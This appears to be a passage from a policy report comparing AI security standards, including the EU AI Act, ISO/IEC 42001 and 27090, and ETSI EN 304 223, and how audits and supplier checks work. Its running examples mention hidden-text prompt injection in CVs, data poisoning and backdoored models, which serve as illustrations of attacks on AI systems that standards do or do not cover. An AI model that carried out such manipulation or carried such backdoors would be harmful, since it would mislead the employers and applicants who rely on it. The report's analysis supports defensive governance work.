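Until the Commission cites a cybersecurity standard, providers have to justify their own choices. The recruitment firm can use NIST's taxonomy to decide which attacks to test, take controls from an international standard and record why it considers the result appropriate. This may be excellent security work, but it doesn't give the firm a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

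Following the draft is a reasonable risk, since the final version will probably resemble it. But CEN-CENELEC warn on the cover that the text may change without notice, and nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. A firm that builds its test programme around the draft could find in 2027 that the committee has changed the acceptance criteria.

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. These would carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was concerned about the delays but had no plans to write any common specifications, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gap. The recruitment firm could use guidance to learn what the Commission thinks "appropriate" means, but guidance would not shift the burden of evidence. Under Article 42,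 systems certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme are also presumed to comply with Article 15, as far as the certificate covers its requirements.

The lack of a full set of standards affects providers unequally. It forces a maker of face-recognition software to hire an independent assessor, while a recruitment firm still assesses itself, but with less guidance than the Act's drafters intended.

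### Suppliers and general-purpose models

The recruitment firm probably did not train its language model from scratch. Article 25(4) covers this situation more directly than anything in NIST's framework. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. To help it meet Article 15, the firm could ask for the results of the supplier's poisoning tests, notice of any change to the model and permission to attack the model in a test environment.

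The duty applies to both sides, so a supplier cannot refuse to discuss it. But the Act does not fix the contents of the agreement, and Article 25 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information. A large supplier can offer standard terms with little in them and call the rest secret. The firm can then accept, argue or buy elsewhere, but it remains responsible for the whole system. Article 99, as adopted in 2024, ties its high-risk fines to the duties of providers, importers, distributors and users, and does not mention the supplier's duty under Article 25(4). The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, which would help small buyers most, but using them is voluntary.

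Free and open-source components are an exception. Someone who publishes a software library, a dataset or a small speech-recognition model under a free licence does not have to sign an agreement with the provider. The exception is easy to defend, because a volunteer who gives away code cannot negotiate with every company that downloads it. But it leaves a gap in the security of the final product, because anyone, including an attacker, can upload a tampered file to a public repository. The provider must still meet Article 15 but cannot demand help from the publisher.

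The exception does not extend to general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Article 53 requires the makers of these models to give providers that want to build on them documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limitations and helps the provider comply with the Act. It must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, how to integrate the model, the type and provenance of the training data, and how the maker selected that data.

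This partly answers Kressel and colleagues' complaint that buyers cannot learn what went into a commercial language model. The recruitment firm can demand to know what kinds of sources the maker used, but Article 53 gives it no right to the data, the weights or proof that nobody poisoned the training set. A statement that the data came from "publicly available web pages" would be true whether or not the model was poisoned.

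If a maker publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence, Article 53 exempts it from the duty to give documentation to downstream providers, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Article 25(4) still applies to that maker, so the recruitment firm could be entitled to a written agreement with a company that owes it no documentation. In practice, the firm will probably just click to accept a licence. It can at least inspect and test the weights, which the customer of a closed model usually cannot do.

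The published headings of prEN 18282 include no clause on suppliers. They do include subclauses on model poisoning, which should give providers some direction on tampered pre-trained components. Checking a model that someone else made is mostly a technical problem, and a contract can only secure the access needed to attempt the check.

### One standard for every use

JTC 21 is writing "horizontal" standards, which apply across all sectors. Bisconti and Galisai argue that such standards can require a provider to manage risk, test its system and keep records. They say the standards cannot set meaningful limits on errors because the tolerable number differs too much between sectors, as with NIST's framework. They also point out that AI is usually one part of a larger system. For example, an AI that predicts equipment failure causes little harm directly, and the risk depends on whether operators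 trust it, how they schedule repairs, and how many false alarms they have had.

One proposal has two layers. A horizontal standard would define the types of tests and the form of the evidence, and each sector would add a profile with its own limits. For evasion attacks, the horizontal standard might specify how to generate altered inputs and report the error rate, while a hospital profile would limit how many tumours a scanner may miss under attack. Laboratories could use the same tools for both layers.

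This is the most convincing answer to the vagueness of "appropriate", and it resembles the division of labour that NIST hoped for between its framework and sector regulators. It has the same weakness, because the firm sets its own limit until somebody writes a profile for recruitment software. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that two authorities may each assume that the other is checking a particular control.

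The other difficulty they raise would remain even with perfect profiles. A conventional test method should give two laboratories the same result, but an AI model can give different outputs to the same input, and fixing every setting makes the test unlike real use. They suggest that standards should call a test reproducible when the properties it measures are stable, even if the outputs differ. Two laboratories attacking the recruitment model would then each report an error rate with a margin, say 4% plus or minus 1 percentage point, and the standard would state how much their results may differ. To keep up with attackers, the standard could also require a periodically updated library of realistic attacks. These ideas are workable, but updating the library leaves it unclear whether a system that passed last year's attacks still conforms.

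### Closed drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how JTC 21 works. It objected that the minutes, working documents and experts' employers are not public, and that large technology companies are overrepresented. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and have consultants name their clients.

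In March 2024, the European Court of Justice found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards and overturned the Commission's refusal to release some to two non-profit organisations (Euronews, 2024). The Commission holds that the ruling applies to a standard only after it is cited in the Official Journal. It argues that drafts are not part of EU law because they have no legal effect, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright. The Commission also noted that anyone can comment during the public enquiry and that governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard.

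These legal arguments are respectable, but they do not address the practical problem. If the committee removed a numeric limit on errors between two drafts, an outsider reading the final text would see only that it has no limit. The minutes might show whether the committee removed it for a good reason, such as the experts thinking the number was scientifically baseless, or a poor one, such as companies finding it too expensive.

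There is little evidence about who takes part in JTC 21's work. The Commission cites a questionnaire by one of the committee's task groups in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But it also says that it has no official statistics and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The campaigners want experts' clients disclosed because an "independent" could be a consultant who works for industry. However, an organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, and consumer representatives sit in all the working groups. The Commission also defends a central role for industry, because the work needs technical experts and companies are the main users of the standards.

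In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important issues remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry ended on 25 November with no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's office announced that Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

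### Why the details are not in the law

The EU could have avoided some of these problems by writing tests and limits into Article 15. But since 1985 it has mostly followed what it calls the New Approach, in which laws contain essential requirements and standards bodies set the technical details. Legislators are poorly placed to choose between methods of attacking a model, and a method written into a statute is slow to replace. Even with a deadline pressing, the AI Omnibus took from November 2025, when the Commission proposed it, until July 2026 to enter into force, and an attack technique can appear and spread in much less time.

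Bisconti and Galisai add that a requirement that exists only in law stays a general principle. Without shared methods, each company would invent its own proof of security, and assessors would have to judge each one with little to compare it to.

Standards bodies have also been slow, which weakens the argument from speed. More than five years passed between the founding of JTC 21 and its first citation. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope, their structure and the level of detail in their technical requirements. Expertise is the better argument, and it does not require secrecy, because a standards body could keep its engineers and still publish its minutes.

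Besides legislators and private committees, the Commission could set the requirements by writing common specifications with any experts it consults. It has told the Ombudsman that it will reconsider whether to write them if CEN and CENELEC deliver standards that do not satisfy the Act.

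## ISO/IEC 42001 certification

While companies wait for the European cybersecurity standard, they can hire an outside auditor to certify that they manage AI according to ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. The certificate covers a company's processes, not the security of its models.

ISO sells the standard, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the identical text as an Indian standard.

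### Clauses, controls and the statement of applicability

A company has to meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support (such as staff and documents), operation, evaluation and improvement. Annex A lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, impact assessment and suppliers. Each control uses "shall", but a company doesn't have to adopt them all. Annex B gives advice on each control, using "should".

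Take the recruitment firm from the previous section, and suppose it retrains its model every week on results that its customers send in. Clause 6 has it do the following:

1. Set criteria for which risks are acceptable.
2. Identify risks and estimate their consequences and, where applicable, their likelihood.
3. Choose controls and compare them with Annex A, to check that it has not missed a necessary one.
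4. Write a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the firm has included and left out.
5. Have designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risks.

The statement of applicability matters most to an outsider. A firm that buys all its models can leave out some development controls and say why. It can also add controls of its own. The firm then has to implement the controls it lists. As with an organisation-defined parameter in NIST's catalogue, the choice is the firm's, but an auditor can check whether the firm followed it. The firm has to show its necessary controls to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a customer who wants to see them should put that in the contract.

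None of the standard's 38 controls mentions an attack. Annex B names data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs), and advises organisations to identify such threats. It offers no specific defence against them and doesn't mention evasion or prompt injection. An organisation must consider Annex B's advice, but it doesn't have to explain in its statement of applicability why it rejected any part.

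The complaint about missing countermeasures is therefore correct for this standard, though Annex D suggests that companies wanting an equally systematic approach to security also adopt ISO/IEC 27001, the certifiable standard for information security. Adopting it would help the recruitment firm protect its servers and passwords but, like the access controls discussed earlier, would do much less against a customer who sends in false hiring results.

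### The audit

Certification companies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI, including what auditors need to know, according to ISO (2025). ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, so for the first year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, certifiers had no published international rules specific to AI. The full text costs 159 Swiss francs, but the contents pages, in ISO/IEC (2025), and part of the final draft are public.

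An audit starts with the scope. The recruitment firm might include its scoring software and leave out a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. The certificate would not cover the chatbot, even if an attacker could reach the same applicants' data through it. The certifier then works out how many days the audit needs, based partly on the number of people involved in the firm's AI work.

The initial audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read documents such as the AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and decide whether the firm is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and compare the firm's practice with its documents.

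Certification auditors can only look at a sample of a firm's records. For example, they might choose four of the year's 52 retrainings and ask for the test report from each. If the firm had skipped the test five times, a random sample of four would miss all five about two times in three.

Auditors record a nonconformity when they find that the firm has broken a requirement. If it is major, meaning that it casts doubt on whether the management system works, the firm has to correct it before it can be certified. For a minor one, such as a single missing report, the firm only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. The standard also requires the firm to look for the cause of a nonconformity and for similar cases elsewhere.

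Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). After the three years, the firm needs a new full audit. The certifier can suspend, withdraw or narrow the scope of the certificate in the meantime.

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, assess certifiers and can use ISO/IEC 42006 to do so. Certifiers can often operate without accreditation, so a buyer should check whether a certifier is accredited.

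The final draft of the auditors' standard, ISO/IEC (2025), has strict rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits. These are good rules, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The audit team as a whole, though not each auditor, must know about AI methods and the client's line of business.

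### What a certificate establishes

The auditor can enforce the firm's own process, including any limits it has set for itself. If the recruitment firm's rules say that hidden text may change the scores of no more than 1% of test CVs, and the firm releases a model for which the figure is 4%, the auditor can record a nonconformity. If the rules cover only accuracy on ordinary CVs, the auditor may find no nonconformity in the same release.

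| Question about the recruitment firm | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Did it reassess risks when it had planned to? | Yes, from dated records |
| Did a manager accept the remaining risks? | Yes, from the signed plan |
| Did its models meet its own release criteria? | Yes, for the releases in the sample |
| Were those criteria strict enough? | Only in fairly obvious cases |
| Can hidden text in a CV raise a candidate's score? | Only what the firm's own tests show, if it ran any |

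An auditor has one way to challenge weak criteria, clause 6.1.2, which requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". An assessment is hard to call valid if it overlooks poisoning in a model retrained on customers' data. But the auditor has to know about poisoning to raise the objection, and the firm can respond by listing the risk and accepting it.

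Other terms in the standard are as vague as those in NIST's framework. The firm repeats its risk assessment at "planned intervals" or when "significant changes" occur, and its objectives must be measurable "if practicable".

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 down into 159 audit questions and applies them to a fictional maker of mobile robots. The company conformed on 143 questions, or 89.9%, but its evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination reached the paper's "High" assurance level on only 49 of those 143. The company had also left its robots' communication network out of the scope, although that network carried the commands to stop.

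These percentages do not measure how real companies perform, because the researchers wrote the evidence and set the thresholds. The invented company would not have received a certificate, since it had seven major nonconformities. The more useful result is that 127 of the 159 questions concerned governance and only 32 concerned a technical part of the robots, so a company can do well on most of such an audit without anyone examining its model closely.

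The final draft of the auditors' standard requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover, but a note says "This is not product liability." The cover is for damage from organisational failings under ISO/IEC 42001. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, nevertheless see a certificate as useful evidence of due care if someone sues the company for negligence.

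The "EN" prefix may confuse buyers in Europe. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, lists the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, which makes it a European standard. But unlike EN 18286, it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certificate gives no presumption of conformity. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) also warns that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the Act.

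### Suppliers, customers and a questionnaire

Annex A has three controls on outside parties. A.10.2 requires a company to allocate responsibilities among itself, its suppliers, its customers and others. A.10.3 requires a process to ensure that the company's use of suppliers' products "aligns with the organization's approach" to responsible AI. A.10.4 requires the company to consider customers' expectations and needs in that approach.

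Suppose the recruitment firm licenses a language model from a large vendor and downloads a free dataset of job descriptions. Its supplier process is a 20-question form, which includes the question "Do you protect your training data against tampering?" The vendor ticks "yes", scores 18 out of 20, and gets a "low risk" rating. Nobody can fill in the form for the dataset, so staff record its web address and licence.

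The auditor picks both components and finds the form, the score, a manager's signature and the record of the download. The firm has established a process and followed it, so it has a good case that it satisfies A.10.3. Yet nobody has tested whether the model contains a backdoor that raises the score of any CV with a particular phrase, or whether an attacker has poisoned the dataset.

Annex B advises firms to match their demands on a supplier to the risk, get adequate documentation, and require the supplier to correct any component that does not perform as intended. Following this advice would improve on only having suppliers tick boxes, and a good auditor might ask why a firm required no more than that from the supplier of its most important component. But the advice isn't binding, and it gives the firm no power over a vendor that refuses.

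The firm could instead test every new version of the model with hidden text and suspicious phrases before using it, and keep the results. This would be much more secure, but the firm would get the same certificate. A customer would have to ask to see the two processes to tell them apart.

If the firm left out A.10.3, it would still have to do some checking of suppliers, because the compulsory clause 8.1 requires it to ensure that relevant products and services from outside are "controlled". The standard doesn't define how much control is enough, so the complaint about third-party components largely holds here too.

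Under Annex B, a company can treat a risk by informing the customer, who can then deal with it. The recruitment firm could add a line to its manual telling employers to look for hidden text in CVs. This is reasonable if employers read the CVs, but if they see only a list of scores, the warning shifts responsibility to them without reducing the risk.

### ISO/IEC 27090

The later ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, does deal with attacks on AI systems. Its official scope is to help organisations understand the consequences of threats specific to AI systems, with "descriptions of how to detect and mitigate such threats" (ISO/IEC, 2026). It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

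The full text of ISO/IEC 27090 is for sale, so most public detail comes from commentary. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide on the independent website ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. The guide criticises the standard for largely disregarding insiders, which is a serious omission because an employee may be well placed to poison training data.

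ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a company cannot be certified against it. The title of the 2025 draft, ISO (2025), included the word "Guidance". The final title does not, but ISO still states in its abstract that the standard "provides guidance". The same division exists elsewhere in the 27000 family. ANSI notes that organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, while ISO/IEC 27002 contains detailed guidance on controls.

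A company can still make the guidance in ISO/IEC 27090 auditable, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies take controls from other sources. The recruitment firm could adopt one of the guidance's defences against poisoning and list it in its statement of applicability. An auditor could then record a nonconformity if the firm failed to use it. Each company decides whether to adopt the guidance in this way.

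### The case for management systems

A management system depends less on a list of attacks, which can go out of date. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* points out that work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The standard took four years to publish. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't name prompt injection, but a firm that follows it has to keep reassessing its risks. If an applicant uses hidden text to get a high score, the firm also has to correct the problem, look for its cause and check for similar weaknesses.

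A management system also makes particular people responsible. Somebody has to approve the recruitment firm's remaining risks, so after an attack the managers cannot easily claim that nobody was responsible for the decision. This is an advantage over a technical test, which can reveal a weakness without assigning anyone to fix it.

Management systems can also keep good security work going. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends building red-teaming into the clauses on operation, evaluation and improvement so that the practice "survives staff changes, vendor shifts, and product pivots."

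These are good arguments for having a management system but weaker ones for relying on the certificate, because a system can preserve bad practices as well as good ones. If nobody at the firm understands clean-label poisoning, the firm may miss it in every annual risk assessment.

### What the audit leaves out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much deeper audits for the developers of the most capable models. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes and staff. They could set their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. By contrast, a 42001 audit of the recruitment firm doesn't require anyone to attack the model, and the firm sets its own limits.

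Timing is another difference. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want automated monitoring and new reviews after major changes. Certification audit visits are annual, and the recruitment firm retrains its model about 52 times between them.

The paper also proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A 42001 auditor, who works largely from the client's records and interviews, could miss a convincing set of false test reports. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI and could benefit from demand for audits, but its arguments about access and timing are still sound. The full proposal would be excessive for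 most recruitment firms.

Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a model alone misses risks from governance, security practices and internal use, so they want to keep examining organisations as well. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also combine the two, using a method that includes interviews with the people involved and an examination of data, models and test results. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. This is early evidence that the combination is practical, though neither trial tested resistance to attack.

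Kim and colleagues share the assumption behind ISO/IEC 42001 that good processes lead to better systems. They say that proving this would take long-term studies across different fields.

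## ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code of practice

EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, deals only with the security of AI, and most of its provisions are requirements. By contrast, none of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions an attack, and ISO/IEC 27090 describes attacks in detail but is only guidance. Of the standards published so far, EN 304 223 is the strongest counterexample to the critics' complaint, though it rarely sets a level of protection that a system has to reach.

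### From a British code to a European Standard

ETSI EN 304 223 began as the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure support among respondents, not whether the code works.

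The department always intended to submit the code to ETSI. The resulting standard is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | The UK government publishes the code and an implementation guide |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| May 2025 | ETSI publishes its version of the guide, TR 104 128 |
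| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | The text goes through ETSI's approval procedure for European Standards |
| December 2025 | ETSI publishes EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |

The whole process took 11 months. The European committee drafting prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, has existed since 2021 and has still not finished it. ETSI had the advantage of starting from a complete text and not having to convince the European Commission that the standard matched a law.

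The wording hardly changed between the UK code and the European Standard, whose definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". DSIT promised to update its code to mirror ETSI's text, but the code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed no update in May 2026. The missing update matters little, because both documents have the same 13 principles and 72 provisions.

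### Roles, phases and principles

ETSI assigns most duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. One company can have several roles. If the recruitment firm from earlier sections adapts a licensed language model and runs the scoring service itself, it is both a developer and a system operator. The employers' staff who read the scores are end-users, who mostly receive information and protection.

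ETSI defines the last group, "affected entities", as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes a job applicant whom the software rejects. The UK code has the same wording, and ETSI did not correct the error during its approval procedure. The error does little harm because only one recommendation, on support after a security incident, depends on the term.

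The principles follow a system's life from design to disposal. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should".

| Phase | Principles | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 staff awareness, 2 design, 3 threats and risks, 4 human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 assets, 6 infrastructure, 7 supply chain, 8 documentation, 9 testing | 22 | 9 |
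| Secure deployment | 10 communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11 updates, 12 monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, but only two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring are. A system operator must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs for anomalies, including signs of data poisoning, is only a recommendation. A company could therefore log an entire attack, never check the logs and still conform. Hiring independent security testers and repeating the security tests after a major update are also optional.

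### Attacks and countermeasures

| Threat | What ETSI requires | What ETSI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Check and clean data, record where public training data came from | Analyse logs for signs of it |
| Extraction | Protect the model's programming interface, for example by limiting the rate of queries | Check that outputs do not reveal the model's workings or training data |
| Evasion | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Nothing specific |
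| Backdoors | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Prompt injection | Check inputs, give the system only the permissions it needs | Check that outputs do not give users unintended influence |
| Tampered components | Publish file fingerprints, assess risks, re-run evaluations | Make sure outside providers follow the standard |

The requirement on poisoning targets the threat more precisely than anything in the documents discussed so far. Developers, operators and data custodians must check and clean data when they design a model and again when they revise it "in response to user feedback or continuous learning". This applies to the recruitment firm's weekly retraining and to the false spam reports that NIST's control on inputs would let through.

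However, ETSI doesn't specify how to check the data. The implementation guide's example for a fraud detection model is to remove "incorrect or malicious entries" from the training data, which mostly restates the aim. A firm that checked only the labels would conform but miss clean-label poisoning.

ETSI EN 304 223 mentions indirect prompt injection only in the introduction, as one of the risks that make AI different from other software. Its closest provisions are general. Limiting a system's permissions would reduce the damage from an attack on an AI assistant, but it would not protect the recruitment firm, whose model only needs to read and score CVs. The recommendation on unintended influence covers operators and end-users, and an applicant who hides instructions in a CV is arguably neither.

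The complaint about missing countermeasures is therefore only partly right here. Poisoning, extraction and tampered components each have at least one mandatory countermeasure, but there is none specific to backdoors, and evasion is covered only by an instruction to withstand it.

### What an assessor could check

Two of the provisions are easy to check. Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes" for model components they make available to others. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An assessor can see whether the developer has published the hashes, recompute them and compare. Developers and operators must also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw. An assessor can confirm that the policy exists, though they might quibble over whether it is "clear".

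Two other requirements are open to interpretation. Developers and operators must evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures" to secure their models, data and training pipelines. The standard does not define "appropriate". Read literally, the provision also requires them only to identify measures, so a firm that lists measures and adopts none could argue that it conforms. Where training data or model weights could be confidential, developers must also put "proportionate protections" in place. One firm could take this to mean a password, and another encryption and a locked server room.

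The provision on adversarial attacks has the opposite problem, because it has no qualifier. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand" such attacks. No known defence stops every attack, so either no system conforms or assessors have to set their own limit. ETSI's committee evidently knew this, since it wrote in another provision that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls. Yet in announcing the standard, ETSI (2026) quoted the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, promising organisations "full confidence" in secure AI systems, a promise the standard does not support.

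ETSI's standard also lets operators apply controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", after weighing considerations that include cost. The two email companies that set different limits on phishing could both conform, but only if they had cleaned their users' spam reports before retraining and prepared a recovery plan for the system. The standard therefore sets minimum requirements for part of the process, which NIST's framework does not.

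*Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for DSIT, contains some of the missing figures. It uses four scenarios: a chatbot built on another company's language model, a fraud detection system, a large language model provider, and a small organisation that releases its own model. In the chatbot scenario, the company patches critical software vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days. In the guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

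These figures are examples, and organisations may meet the provisions in other ways. A buyer who wants the 48-hour limit has to put it in a contract. The limit also applies to flaws in software, and a company that discovers poisoned training data may need much longer to retrain its model.

### Undocumented models and components

Suppose the recruitment firm finds a free model that ranks CVs very well but comes with no information about who trained it or on what data. Under principle 7 and a related provision in principle 2, it has to do the following:

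1. Carry out a security risk assessment and due diligence that cover AI-specific risks.
2. Justify in writing why it is using a component that is not "well-documented or secured". ETSI's example of a reason is that no other supplier exists.
3. Put mitigating controls in place.
4. Share the documentation with end-users in an accessible form.
5. Re-run evaluations on the model before using it.

This is much more specific than the supplier controls in ISO/IEC 42001, which a firm could satisfy with a questionnaire. Telling end-users is a particularly good idea because an employer who learns that the model's origin is unknown may ask difficult questions or choose another product.

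The duty to justify falls only on system operators. If the recruitment firm adapted the model and sold it to employers who ran it themselves, the firm would be a developer. It would still have to assess the risks and apply mitigating controls, but the employers would have to write the justification, although they know less about the model. Developers *should* give operators documentation that includes the sources of training data, but this is only a recommendation, and a developer that ignored it could leave its customers unaware that they had anything to justify.

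ETSI also doesn't define "well-documented" or say what counts as a sufficient reason. The guide's fraud detection scenario, which ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps, is lenient on this point. A vendor finds a model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any other. The model has no documentation, and its developer can't provide more details. The vendor adopts it anyway because few false alarms are a selling point, and records how it compared with other models.

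That comparison is weak evidence that the model is secure. A backdoor that made the model approve any payment with a certain reference number would not raise the number of false alarms, so the model would do just as well in the comparison. An attacker who wanted people to download a tampered model would also want it to perform well.

The vendor's precautions are better than its justification. It scans the file for hidden program code, tests the model against adversarial inputs, and introduces it gradually on low-risk cases with extra monitoring. It also hires former members of the model's development team to help with testing. A small firm could manage the scan and the gradual introduction, but it would rarely be able to find or hire the original developers. None of these measures guarantees that a backdoor would be found, though gradual introduction limits the damage one could do.

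DSIT's code has two smaller problems. It probably does not cover companies that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them, which could exempt an online shop for other people's models. It also requires operators to tell end-users before updating a model, and the guide suggests at least a month's notice. The recruitment firm updates its model every week, so it would have to announce a schedule instead of each change, or retrain less often, which might help security by leaving more time for tests.

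### Who can enforce it

The UK code and the European Standard are both voluntary. DSIT defines "shall" in the code as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". National bodies had to adopt the European Standard by September 2026, but this only puts it in their catalogues and does not legally require companies to follow it.

ETSI EN 304 223 also gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, because the Commission did not request it and has not cited it as a harmonised standard. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. European buyers could easily miss this, since the document is a European Standard on AI security and explains how the roles it defines relate to those in the Act.

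The next gap is that the UK guide leaves out methods for verifying conformity, on the grounds that standards bodies handle these separately and that the certification industry has a key role. ETSI is using a companion document, TS 104 216, to set out how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK. Until assessors share a method, two of them could disagree about the recruitment firm's "proportionate protections" and have no way to settle it. ETSI has also published a general specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Continuous auditing would suit a model that changes every week better than an annual audit.

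A customer can already make the standard binding by writing it into a contract. A hospital could require its supplier to follow EN 304 223 and deliver the inventory, the recovery plan and the test results. Governments could do the same through procurement, but as of December 2026 neither the UK nor the EU appeared to have a general rule requiring the standard in public contracts.

Future rules under the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could refer to EN 304 223, much as Texas law refers to NIST's profile. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an October statement to Parliament, the UK's AI minister argued that the country "cannot rely solely" on AI developers to assess their own risks, and said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026). An amendment tabled on 19 October would help the government learn how AI security incidents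 happen, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment does not oblige anyone to follow a standard.

### Compliance without security

Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance* (2025) calls the guide a very positive step but raises an objection to this type of document. In the law firm's experience, an organisation can be "entirely standards compliant and still have poor security". Compliance can even make security worse when it becomes a goal in its own right, especially if compliance and security share a budget.

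This could happen under EN 304 223. Suppose the recruitment firm has one security engineer, who spends three months on the asset inventory, training programme, audit trail and disclosure policy, all of which are mandatory and easy for an assessor to check. Nobody has time to test the model on CVs with hidden text, which the standard doesn't specifically call for, so any applicant can manipulate the model even though the firm's paperwork is good.

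Mishcon de Reya add that the guide's controls may be hard for small firms and start-ups to implement, and that they will need revising once people have measured how well they work. ETSI has announced a technical report, TR 104 159, with "more prescriptive specifications" for generative AI where necessary. Its announced subjects are deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Apart from confidentiality, these are mostly about what people do with a model's output, so the report may add little on attacks against the model.

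The objection does not show that firms would be safer without the standard. Without it, the engineer might have spent those three months testing CVs, or might have had no budget at all. There is no evidence yet on whether EN 304 223, which is a year old, does more good than harm, but there is some for an older British scheme.

### The evidence from Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. It has five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. Many of the requirements are stated plainly. For instance, organisations have to install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days of release. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor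 also tests the systems. Certificates last a year, and the government requires one for some of its contracts. The scheme was still growing in September 2026, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026).

The government's impact evaluation, published in 2024, relied largely on surveys and interviews. About four in five certified organisations were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. This is weak evidence of better security, because organisations that have paid for a certificate are likely to think well of it and may not notice successful attacks.

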